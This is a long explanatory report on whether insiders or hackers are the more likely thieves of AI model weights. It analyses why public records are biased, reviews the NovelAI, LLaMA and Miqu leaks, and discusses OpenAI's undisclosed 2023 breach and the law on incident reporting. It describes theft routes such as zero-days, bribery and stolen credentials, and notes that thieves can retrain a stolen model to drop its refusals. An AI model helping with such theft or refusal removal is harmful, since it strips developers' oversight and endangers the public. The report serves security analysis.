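# Why public evidence cannot settle whether insiders or hackers pose the greater risk of AI model weight theft

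## The question, and the steps by which a theft becomes public

An AI model's weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to user input. They are stored in files on the developer's servers, and anyone who copies those files can run the model on other machines without the developer. People who work on AI security broadly agree that losing the weights would be serious, but they disagree about whether the more likely thief is an employee or contractor with permission to use the files or a hacker without it.

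Stealing weights is attractive because a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief avoids both the training cost and the developer's supervision. A company that sells access over the internet can watch for misuse and cut a customer off, but it can do neither with a copy on someone else's computers. The thief can also retrain that copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half of his working time thinking about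 how to protect the one file that holds the weights.

Banerjee, however, points out in a quickly written forum post on thieves' motives that stolen weights add little if freely downloadable models trail the closed ones by only a couple of months. Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research itself. A lagging country could use such a model to catch up.

An insider here is someone who misuses access that an organisation has granted them. An outside intrusion, or hack, is unauthorised entry by someone with no granted access. The official US definition of an insider threat, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), is broader because it includes harm that a person with authorised access does "wittingly or unwittingly". An employee whom a hacker tricks into opening a malicious file might count as an insider threat under that definition, but this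 report would class the case as an outside intrusion. Some thefts would use both routes, such as when a recruited employee helps an intruder or an intruder logs in with stolen staff credentials. Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, is a separate problem because it copies abilities without taking the weights.

### No confirmed theft, and two sets of worries

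The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true a year later. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) and the Israeli news story *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026), published on 5 and 6 December, both describe the theft of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as something that could happen, not something that has. Because the report's finding covers only confirmed, publicly documented thefts, it can't rule out that a thief took a model unnoticed, or that a company noticed a theft and kept quiet.

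So the argument about insiders and hackers relies on other evidence. For insiders, the argument is mainly about access. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, illustrated the risk with a calculation in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights, and the chief executive is 98% sure of each one that they won't leak them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. Nevo considers 98% generous, given what the weights are worth and how many ways there are to bribe, persuade or blackmail someone.

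The calculation is correct, but it treats the 50 people as independent, and nobody has measured the 2%. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress called AI 2027, Dean (2025) starts by assuming that about 0.5% of key staff at the leading US company are leaking to a rival power. Dean takes that to be roughly the rate of spies among the most important people on the Manhattan Project. Replacing 2% with 0.5% in Nevo's calculation lowers the chance of at least one leaker among 50 people to about 22%. With the 1,000 or so employees who Dean assumes handle weights in their daily research, the chance rises to near certainty. Dean also judges that weak protection against insiders kept OpenAI and Anthropic at the second of RAND's five security levels.

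The March 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of passing AI secrets to two Chinese companies, gave this side a real case, though it concerned trade secrets. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called guarding against every insider a near impossible task. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, said some smaller AI companies had not thought about the problem at all. Yet the same article describes insiders and espionage as "only a sliver" of the threats AI companies face, and neither Pugh nor Carlin ranks insiders above hackers. RAND doesn't either; its experts generally agreed only that insiders are a significant source of risk. Dean comes closest to ranking insiders first, but Dean's claim is about what labs are worst at, which may differ from what is most likely to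 happen.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a more recent RAND report, concerns the theft of research know-how. Experts consulted for the report rated human-intelligence threats and weaknesses in personnel practice as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the leading states. Those ratings can't be assumed to apply to weight theft, because people can memorise know-how and pass it on in conversation, but they can't memorise weights. The files for a leading model run to terabytes, and a developer can gather them on a few guarded servers. An insider, like a hacker, has to get all that data out of the building or over the network.

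People who point to hackers mostly mean foreign intelligence services. Mehta recounts that Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences were well below what it takes to stop a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the government should require the labs to do much more. Their evidence is the weakness of the labs' defences, which does not clearly make hackers a greater risk than insiders, because Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its measures were insufficient against both sophisticated insiders and state hackers. The Washington Times (2024) carried a third-hand anecdote from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, whose investigators had looked into AI labs, about a lab security official who understood little about Chinese technology theft.

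Nevo, who did the insider arithmetic, also gives the best account of why state hackers would succeed. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the maker, so no fix exists when an attacker uses it. An ordinary criminal group might have one or two, which several layers of defence can withstand, but a state may have dozens or hundreds. Chinese rules require any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the government passes them to its own hackers. Machine-learning software is also "shockingly insecure", even by industry standards.

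Specialists partly agree. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, gathered the views of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, who ranked deterring theft or sabotage by states as most important. Workshop organisers also anonymously polled security professionals on whether a state would steal a leading US model before 2030. Dean reports "strong consensus" among them and interprets their answer as a sign that present security is far from enough.

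Neither poll is about hacking, though. A state is an actor, while hacking is a route, and states also recruit. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a loyal candidate in a job at the company. If China obtained a model through an engineer on its payroll, the people who worry about states and the people who worry about insiders would both have been right. RAND's interviews suggest where the real uncertainty sits: the experts agreed fairly well about what amateurs and criminals can do, much less about states, and less still about how often anyone uses each route. (Nevo is an author of all three of the RAND-linked studies above, so they are not independent witnesses.)

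### Four meanings of "greater risk"

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "greater risk." Someone who calls hacking the greater risk may mean that it accounts for more attempts per year (N), more successful thefts (N × s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed), or more expected harm (N × s × H, where H is the average harm from a success). They may also mean that hacking gives the most capable attacker a better chance in one determined operation. That chance depends on the value of s for that attacker, regardless of how common the route is.

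Hackers almost certainly make more attempts than insiders. Nevo describes tens of thousands of amateur and opportunistic attacks across the economy every year, and adds that capable companies usually detect and stop them. Many attempts with a very low success rate may produce fewer thefts than a handful of attempts by employees who can already read the files.

The harm from a theft depends on what the thief does with the model. A model posted on the open internet is available to every would-be terrorist, whereas a spy agency would probably keep its copy to itself. An analyst who fears mass-casualty misuse will therefore weigh the two outcomes differently from one who fears losing a technological race. Rosen's remark about China and RAND's feasibility scores both concern how capable the attacker is. The scores estimate whether a single operation by a given class of attacker would succeed against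 an average technology company with only basic security. RAND warns that many attempts would raise the overall chance that one succeeds, but it did not estimate how many attempts there are.

Evidence for one of these meanings can be useless for another. A list of known thefts bears most directly on N × s, the number of successful thefts, and includes only those that someone discovered.

### Five steps from a theft to the public record

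A theft of model weights enters the statistics only after five steps. A thief takes the weights, someone notices, an investigator works out how it was done, and someone who knows discloses what happened. Then someone compiling cases, such as a researcher keeping a database or a firm writing an annual report, finds the theft and counts it. The likelihood of each step can differ between insiders and hackers.

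The number of thefts depends on opportunity. Insider theft is easier at a company that lets a thousand people read its weights, and hacking is easier at one with unpatched servers. Tightening one defence may also push a determined attacker towards the other route, so the true ratio of insider thefts to hacks may change from year to year.

Insider and outsider thefts may differ most in how easily they are detected, but it is hard to say which are easier to detect. An intruder has to break in, move from machine to machine and send data out, and each of those actions can trip an alarm. An employee with legitimate access can skip most of them. But the employee acts under a known name among colleagues, and Nevo says there is a lot of evidence that in such cases somebody usually suspects. Skilled intruders can stay hidden for a long time. In the SolarWinds operation, named after a software firm,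 hackers attributed to Russian foreign intelligence put a hidden entrance into updates that 18,000 organisations downloaded, then chose more than 200 of them to exploit. Their dwell time, the interval between an intruder's entry and its discovery, was about 14 months. Insiders can also stay hidden for years. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst, passed secrets to Cuba from 1985 to 2001. Both cases were eventually discovered, so they do not show how long undiscovered ones can last.

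A thief can also reveal the theft. Banerjee expects a state to keep a stolen model secret, because exposure would harm its diplomatic relations and prompt the labs to tighten security. A thief who believes that AI should be open to all might publish the model. The developer could then confirm the theft, for instance by typing a secret phrase that it had trained the model to react to. Whether a thief reveals the theft depends on motive, and only indirectly on whether the thief is an insider or a hacker. Thefts by states, the attackers whom Rosen and Neuberger fear most, would therefore be the least likely to become public in this way.

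Thefts that combine insider access with outside hacking are the easiest to misclassify. A hacker using an engineer's password looks like the engineer in the access logs, so an investigator who stops there will suspect the wrong person. An investigator who finds the hacker may never learn that the engineer sold the password. Classification schemes also differ on whether "unwitting" insiders count as insiders. RAND ranks insiders at the same level as organised cybercrime, on the ground that similar defences work against both. That is sensible for planning defences, but an assessment of whether a company can withstand attackers at that level does not show which of the two would get in.

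Next, someone must decide to disclose the theft. An employer that catches a dishonest employee may prefer a quiet dismissal to a scandal. If it goes to the authorities, a prosecution puts a name, dates and a method on the public record. Foreign hackers seldom end up in court, and when their target is a government, secrecy often covers the details. Even for SolarWinds, the public knows which networks the attackers entered but not everything they copied, partly because governments classify such details and companies play them down. Recruited spies differ from employees who steal for themselves. Nevo says that both sides tend not to want to talk about planted agents, so known cases are "few and far between". The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of incident reports and threat intelligence second in importance, just behind deterring states, which suggests that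 they consider current sharing inadequate.

The last step is compiling the known cases, and the result depends on the compiler's rules. RAND's list of attack methods includes some that have no public evidence, because several experts said real cases exist. A compiler who required documents would leave those methods out. Compilers can also disagree about leaks of actual weights, such as those of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024. RAND counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly. Nevo thinks neither is the kind of event to worry about, since both companies had been handing the files out rather freely. Both leaks apparently came from people who had been given access. Depending on the compiler, the record for leading models therefore contains either no cases, or one or two that look more like insider leaks than hacks.

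### The arithmetic

The observation probability of a route is the chance that a theft by that route is detected, correctly classified and made public. If H thefts by hackers each have probability p of reaching the public, and I thefts by insiders each have probability q, then the expected public record contains H × p hacker cases and I × q insider cases. Dividing one by the other gives

observed ratio = true ratio × ratio of observation probabilities

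or, in symbols, (H × p) / (I × q) = (H / I) × (p / q). The observed ratio matches the true one only when p equals q. Any other value produces selection bias, the error that arises when the cases one sees differ systematically from those one does not. H and I together make up the denominator, the true number of events from which the known cases come. Nobody has it.

Suppose, for illustration, that hackers have stolen weights 10 times and insiders 5 times. Victims notice a quarter of the hackers' thefts, investigators establish the route in 80% of those, and half of the resulting cases become public, so 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 10% of hackers' thefts enter the public record. Victims notice three quarters of the insiders' thefts, investigators always identify the culprit, and 80% of the cases become public, so 0.75 × 1 × 0.8 = 60% of insiders' thefts enter the record. The expected record is 10 × 0.10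 = 1 theft by hackers and 5 × 0.60 = 3 by insiders. It would contain three times as many thefts by insiders, although hackers committed twice as many. At each step, the insiders' rate is at most three times the hackers', but the rates multiply, so a theft by an insider is six times as likely to become public.

If the two probabilities were swapped, the same 15 thefts would yield an expected 6 public cases by hackers and 0.5 by insiders, turning the hackers' actual lead of two to one into an apparent lead of twelve to one. The formula gives the size of the distortion for given values of p and q, but it can't be used to find those values. An observer who saw 1 hacker case and 3 insider cases could conclude that hackers had committed more thefts only after establishing that insider thefts are more than three times as likely to become public.

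The example assumes that when investigators can't establish the route, the theft is left out of both columns. If they instead blame an insider for a hacker's theft, it moves from the hacker column to the insider column, and the simple formula no longer holds. The figures of 1 and 3 are also averages. If hackers commit ten thefts and each has a 10% chance of becoming public, the probability that the public learns of none of them is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%.

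Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed thefts of model weights by either insiders or hackers. With an assumption about how visible such thefts are, this empty record can put a rough upper limit on their number. It cannot show the ratio of insider to hacker thefts, even after correcting for bias, because zero divided by zero is undefined. Both camps therefore argue from related events, such as leaked models, breached company networks and stolen trade secrets, all of which had to pass through the same five steps before anyone could cite them.

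## Model weights known to have leaked: NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

At least three times, someone has published model weights that a developer had meant to restrict. The leaks involved NovelAI's image generator in October 2022, Meta's language model LLaMA in March 2023, and a language model from the French company Mistral, posted as "Miqu", in January 2024. Hackers seem to have taken NovelAI's model, while LLaMA and Miqu seem to have come from people who had permission to hold the files. This two-to-one count does not establish that insiders are the greater risk, though it may at first suggest it.

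### NovelAI

Anlatan, an American company, runs NovelAI, a subscription website that began with AI-written stories. On 3 October 2022 it added a generator of anime-style pictures, built by training Stable Diffusion, a publicly released image model, on such pictures. Customers paid $10 to $25 a month to generate images on the company's servers, but never received the model itself.

Three days later, anyone could download the model, because hackers had attacked NovelAI's server and released it with its training code, according to Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*. NovelAI's developer, Anlatan, announced on Twitter the same day that someone had broken into its repository on GitHub, a website where programmers store code, and that source code had leaked. It is unclear whether the company noticed the break-in itself or found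 its files online.

Nearly two months later, in a takedown notice to GitHub, Anlatan (2022) accused a user of distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The company listed 23 further copies of that user's repository and entered "N/a" for the alleged infringer's contact details. The user was passing on the leaked files but may not have been the intruder. Neither Anlatan's notice nor Zhang and colleagues name the intruder.

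In December 2022 it was still not public how the intruder got in. Anyone with a valid password or access token can open a private GitHub repository, and the intruder could have stolen one or bought one from an employee. A purchase would make this a mixed case, involving both an insider and a hacker. Anlatan is the only source for calling the leak a hack. Zhang and colleagues were studying the art market and needed only the date of the leak, so they do not independently confirm the method.

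### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, approving them case by case. According to The New York Times (2023), it released the model to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. Thousands of people whom Meta did not employ therefore had authorised access to the weights, on computers it did not control.

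Within about a week the files were on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* attributes the post to a user called "llamanon", who shared the smallest and largest of the four versions as a torrent, a way of passing large files directly between users' computers. Someone then suggested on Meta's GitHub page that the company add the link to "save bandwidth", a request that CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also describes. Meta has not explained how it learned of the leak, but the request put the link on a page that its own engineers maintained.

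Meta said little about the leak. Nellis's *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* quoted the company as saying that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but reported that it would keep releasing its tools to approved researchers. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak when asked. Later that month, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl and its copies, saying they infringed its copyright or used its property without authorisation. Ten days later, someone filed a counter-notice disputing the copyright claim.

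Meta's remark about the approval process fits several possibilities. An approved researcher may have passed the files on, someone may have won approval under a false name, or a hacker may have copied the files from a researcher's computer. In the last case, the leak began with an intrusion, though not at Meta. The company may know which of these happened. Analytics India Magazine reports that the leaker left a unique identifier, meant for tracing leaks, in the files, and that Meta had taken no visible action several days later. No other account here supports this report. If it is right, Meta could have identified whose copy leaked without telling the public.

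### Miqu

The Mistral model also appeared on 4chan. Early testers found that it matched or beat Mixtral, the company's strongest openly released model, on most tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* recounts that some people suspected Mistral, which often released models with little publicity, had posted it itself, while others suspected a rogue employee or customer.

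Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, responded on the social network X, blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He did not identify the employee further. The model was an old one that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its numbers were stored less precisely to shrink the file. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise its model.

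If each customer's copy had its own watermark, Mistral could have matched the leaked file to one customer, but a watermark shared by all the copies would have shown only that the model was Mistral's. Outsiders can't tell which kind Mistral used, so they depend on Mensch's account of how the model leaked. His account is plausible, but a company has an obvious reason to prefer a story in which a customer's employee leaked an old model to one in which someone broke into its servers.

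### Takers who publish

All three leaks are publicly known because whoever took the files, or someone who got them from that person, posted them online. Publication makes two of the five steps between a theft and the public record unnecessary: the developer's security team does not have to notice the theft, and its management does not have to decide whether to disclose it. Anyone who doubts the leak can download the model and run it. The evidence also lasts because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, nobody can recall every copy of weights that the public has downloaded.

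NovelAI's leak had a measurable effect on art prices. Zhang and colleagues collected 197,068 orders from a Chinese website where customers commission artists, and compared anime character paintings, which the leaked model could imitate, with wallpaper art, which it could not. They estimate that free access to the model cut the average price of the anime work by 64% and raised the number of orders by 121%. The study was possible because the leak was sudden and public. If a rival company had copied the same files and used them only for its own research, prices and orders would not have shifted, and Anlatan would probably not have announced a leak.

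A state would probably keep a stolen model secret, as Banerjee expects, and so would a rival company trying to catch up with the developer. Watermarks and identifiers can't reveal such a theft unless the owner sees the stolen copy or at least its answers. These three cases therefore don't include the thieves security specialists fear most, and neither would more cases of the same kind.

The effect on a count can be large. Let *g* be the share of thefts by some route that end in publication, and *d* the chance that a theft the taker keeps secret becomes public anyway. If everyone hears of published thefts and investigators classify them correctly, the observation probability for that route is

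*g* + (1 − *g*) × *d*

Suppose that people with authorised access have taken weights 4 times and published them twice, while hackers have taken weights 20 times and published them once. If no secret theft ever becomes public (*d* = 0), the public sees two cases through authorised access and one hack, although hackers took weights five times as often. The public would see the same record if those three were the only thefts that had ever happened. If instead 5% of the secret thefts became public, the 19 hidden hacks would add about one known case on average, and each route would have about two known cases.

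The three leaks provide no information about how often thieves who keep stolen weights secret are insiders rather than hackers. Hacking would be more common than it appears from public cases only if these thieves hacked more often than thieves who publish. States use both insiders and hacking, and an enthusiast who wants everyone to have a model may be either an employee or a hacker.

Some thieves reveal themselves through extortion, without publishing any weights. *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an entry in an online incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reports that hackers stole source code from Mistral and threatened to leak it. Mistral confirmed a breach connected with a contaminated software development kit (a package of ready-made code) and said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. This kind of extortion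 requires the victim to know about the theft, and often the public too.

In the other case, 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* reports that a hacker who had broken into the AI music company Suno gave a news site information about the songs used for training. The hacker had also accessed customers' data. According to the music blog Nialler9's *Suno hack alleges the AI music generator scraped Youtube, Deezer, podcasts*, the break-in happened in November 2025, and Suno knew about it and contained it but said nothing publicly. It became public the following July because the hacker chose to disclose it. Both reports concern source code and other company data, so neither adds to the count of leaked weights. But Suno's silence shows that a company can detect an intrusion and still leave the public to learn of it from the intruder.

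### Whether the leaks were thefts

An official report can say that no theft of weights is confirmed, even though thousands of people have downloaded leaked models, partly because some of these leaks fit the word "theft" better than others. The NovelAI leak fits best, since its developer, Anlatan, had kept the files private and complained that people were distributing code from a repository they had no permission to enter. Anyone who excludes this case must either require stronger confirmation than a company's announcement and takedown notice, or decide that a specialised model built on a free one doesn't count.

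LLaMA's recipients, by contrast, had permission to hold the files but not to pass them on. If one of them was the source, the offence was closer to breaching a licence than to hacking, and Meta's takedown request concerned copyright and unauthorised use. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, doubted the word "leak" and put it in quotation marks in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published by the U.S. Senate (2023). They argued that Meta had protected the release so lightly that it "should have known" the model would spread, and pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta has since released later Llama models for anyone to download, so it can't have regarded public weights as a disaster in themselves. Mensch also played down Mistral's loss, saying that the company had distributed the old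 model "quite openly".

These two leaks are poor guides to the risk at a laboratory that keeps its weights on its own servers. Nevo illustrated the insider risk with a calculation in which 50 employees could read the weights. Suppose that each person with access, independently of the others, has a 99.9% chance of never leaking them. The chance that none of the 50 leaks them is then about 95%. For the 4,000 outside researchers to whom Meta released LLaMA, it is about 2%. The LLaMA leak is therefore better evidence about the risk of giving weights to thousands of people than about the risk of trusting a few dozen employees.

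### Testing the count

Three cases are too few to establish which route is more common, even if the sample is unbiased. If half of all published leaks came through authorised access and half through intrusion, a random set of three would include at least two through authorised access half the time. If only a fifth came through authorised access, this would still happen about one time in ten.

The count also depends on judgment calls, such as whether to include a fourth leak. Stable Diffusion, the model on which Anlatan built its image generator, reportedly appeared on 4chan before its official release date, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. It is a weak example of theft because its developer was about to publish it anyway, but someone who counts LLaMA and Miqu might count it too.

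| How the compiler counts | Authorised access | Intrusion |
|---|---:|---:|
| The three leaks as people usually describe them | 2 | 1 |
| LLaMA's leaker got the files through a false application and counts as an outsider | 1 | 2 |
| Only the developer's own employees and contractors count as insiders, and other recipients go in a separate category | 0 | 1 |
| Only LLaMA and Miqu count, because NovelAI's model was too specialised | 2 | 0 |
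| Stable Diffusion also counts, on the assumption that someone with early access leaked it | 3 | 1 |

Reclassifying LLaMA alone reverses the result, and doing so would require only a fact about how one person obtained a download in early 2023. The stricter definition of an insider changes the result even more, because no public evidence shows that a Meta employee leaked LLaMA, and Mensch blamed a customer's employee rather than one of Mistral's. Under that definition, none of the three cases is a known example of the danger that Nevo's calculation describes, in which a trusted member of staff steals the weights.

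## OpenAI's 2023 breach, and whether current law would make it public

The public knows about the leaks of NovelAI's model, LLaMA and Miqu because someone posted the files. When an intruder keeps what they take, the victim usually decides whether anyone else finds out. OpenAI told its staff and board about its 2023 breach, but not the public. The breach became public about 15 months later, through two anonymous sources.

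### The breach and the dispute over it

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times story that revealed the breach in July 2024. The hacker therefore stole research information but no weights.

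Executives told employees about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), another reprint, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that they also told the board. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to the country's security, since they took the hacker to be a private person whom nothing linked to another state. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

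The first reason would also apply to stolen weights, which contain no customer account details. The second depends on the company's judgment of who the hacker was. That judgment may have been right, but state hackers have good reason to pose as lone amateurs, and the FBI could not compare this intruder with others it was tracking if it did not know about the breach. The published reports do not explain how the hacker got in, who noticed, or how long the intrusion lasted. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that an employee helped the hacker, for example by selling a password.

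Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on keeping future AI systems safe, complained about the company's weak security, but not about its silence. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises a podcast interview in which he said he had written a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key research secrets. Colleagues and some leaders mostly called the memo helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI suffered what he described as a major security incident, which the Times identified as the forum breach, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He says this made the leadership very unhappy and that human resources gave him an official warning.

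OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. The immediate cause was a document on safety and security that he had shared with outside researchers. The company said the document contained sensitive information, but he said he had removed anything sensitive. He also says the company told him that the earlier memo was the reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* reports that these included his "characterizations of our security". The memo and the warning remain private, so outsiders have only the two sides' accounts.

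The firing reached the press quickly. Silicon UK reported that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. So the public heard that OpenAI suspected two insiders of leaking before it heard that a hacker had broken in more than a year earlier. A list of OpenAI's publicly known security incidents compiled in May 2024 would have included the alleged insider leak but not the hack.

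### What a company gains and loses by disclosing

Executives at an AI company who learn that someone has copied confidential files are likely to worry first about the company's reputation. Adams and Moore (2025), in *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?*, note that companies fear damage to their reputation if they discuss incidents openly. Business customers who send the company their own documents may wonder whether those are safe, even if the thief never touched them. Investors may conclude that the company is worth less, especially if its main asset is a model that someone else can now run.

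Lawsuits follow the disclosure of an attack almost automatically, according to the accounting researchers Amir, Levi and Livne in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They think litigation is probably the real reason companies stay silent, although the companies usually say the attack was immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors. *The Dark Web and Capital Markets* (Brau, Itkonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies, regulators and governments also worry that explaining how a breach worked would show criminals how to carry out another. A company that confirms the theft of model weights also assures potential buyers that the file is genuine.

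Companies also have selfish reasons to disclose. Silence about a material risk can itself create legal liability, and it prevents lawsuits only while the risk stays secret. Adams and Moore also cite evidence that fuller disclosure can lower a company's cost of capital, since investors who know more about its risks may demand less compensation for uncertainty.

If a company discloses a breach, rival developers can search their own networks for the same intruder, police can investigate, and governments can learn that a foreign power might have a particular model. The company receives only a small part of these benefits but bears most of the harm from disclosure, so it will tend to disclose less than would be best for everyone.

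A confidential call to the FBI would have given OpenAI some of the benefits of public disclosure with much less damage to its reputation. OpenAI chose not to make one, which suggests that its executives either really considered the breach minor or worried about losing control of the information. The Times report supports the first explanation, but it relies on sources describing what the executives thought.

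### How often companies withhold attacks

Researchers can study concealed attacks only if they later come to light. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, examined 276 attacks on 156 companies listed on US stock markets between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases (52%), the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47 (17%), the company had known for at least two days and kept quiet until an outsider discovered the attack. In the remaining 86 (31%), outsiders discovered the attack and the company either called it immaterial or ignored the reports.

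The withheld attacks seem to have been worse. In the month after an outsider exposed a withheld attack, the company's share price fell by an average of 3.56% relative to the market, compared with 0.72% after a company disclosed an attack itself. Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as reacting to the attack, although the researchers report that the result holds when they try to separate the two effects. Two other measures also suggest that withheld attacks were worse, but the evidence is weaker. Withheld attacks averaged 4.92 on a ten-point severity index, and disclosed ones averaged 4.32. The companies' own damage estimates averaged 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but that comparison covers only 32 companies, and the difference could be chance.

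Amir and colleagues then used the share prices to estimate when managers disclose. In their model, investors can't tell whether a silent company is hiding an attack, so they mark its shares down by *q* × *L*, where *q* is the probability that it is hiding one and *L* is the average loss from hidden attacks. Disclosing an attack instead lowers the share price by the attack's cost. Managers know that cost, so they disclose attacks that cost less than *q* × *L* and hide larger ones.

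The largest loss worth disclosing is *q* × *L*. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that limit, their average is half the limit. The average disclosed loss was 0.72%, which puts the limit at 1.44%. Taking 3.56% as *L* gives

*q* = 1.44 / 3.56 ≈ 0.40

On this estimate, managers disclose an attack once investors think there is a 40% chance that they are hiding one. The precision of that figure is doubtful because the 0.72% fall was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the same reasoning applies to AI companies. If nobody suspects a theft, *q* is close to zero, and almost any theft is worth hiding. OpenAI also had no publicly traded shares in 2023, so it had no public share price that could fall while it stayed silent.

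The 17% figure omits attacks that stayed concealed, so it doesn't measure the share of all attacks that companies conceal. If outsiders eventually discover half of all concealed attacks, the 47 cases in the sample imply a total of 94. If they discover one in ten, the total is 470, more than three times the number that companies disclosed.

The sample also provides little evidence about stolen research. In 206 of the 276 attacks, intruders accessed confidential records such as card numbers, medical data and passwords. Those records belong to people who may notice fraud and complain, as customers of the retailer Target did in 2013. Amir and colleagues grouped thefts of intellectual property with attacks that interrupt a company's services, and the combined category had only 58 cases. Stolen weights are more like intellectual property than card numbers, and their theft would not show up on customers'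 bank statements.

Brau and colleagues looked for stolen data on the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software to reach and where criminals advertise what they have stolen. They tracked weekly offers to sell data from companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange between 2020 and early 2025. Long periods with unusually many offers and no later disclosure, which they call "shadow breaches", were as common as disclosed breaches. Some of the companies may not have known they had lost data, since those that monitored the dark web were more likely to disclose. Criminals also advertise old or invented data, and two of the five researchers work for the company that supplied the figures.

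Companies that disclose breaches can take months to do so. A commercial database lists 977 disclosed breaches, 385 of them with the date the company first learned of the breach. In those 385 cases, companies took an average of 42 days to discover the breach and another 89 days to disclose it. The delay varies even among victims of the same attack. Thirty listed companies lost data at the same time in an attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The first to disclose did so after four or five months, and the largest group took more than a year.

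The security company BlackFog found an even larger gap. According to CIO Dive (2026), it counted 264 publicly disclosed ransomware attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 and 2,160 that victims had not disclosed, about eight times as many. The undisclosed cases come from websites where gangs list their victims, and gangs have reason to exaggerate. A spy who never advertises stolen files would not appear in BlackFog's count or in Brau and colleagues' count.

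These figures are good evidence that companies hide many attacks, and perhaps the worst ones. But none of them separates thefts by staff from thefts by hackers, so they can't show whether companies hide one kind more often than the other. A researcher would need to know that to correct a count of known cases for the hidden ones.

### What a developer would have to report now

OpenAI made its decision before any law dealt specifically with thefts from AI developers. A listed company in the United States must now disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, though it can delay in some cases, but that rule is meant to protect investors. Newer rules address AI models specifically.

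California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the state about any "critical safety incident". Under the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this includes unauthorised access to a model's weights or their removal from the developer's systems, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copies the weights and uses them quietly for research, the developer does not have to report it. The duty would begin only when someone injured people with the stolen model, perhaps years after the theft.

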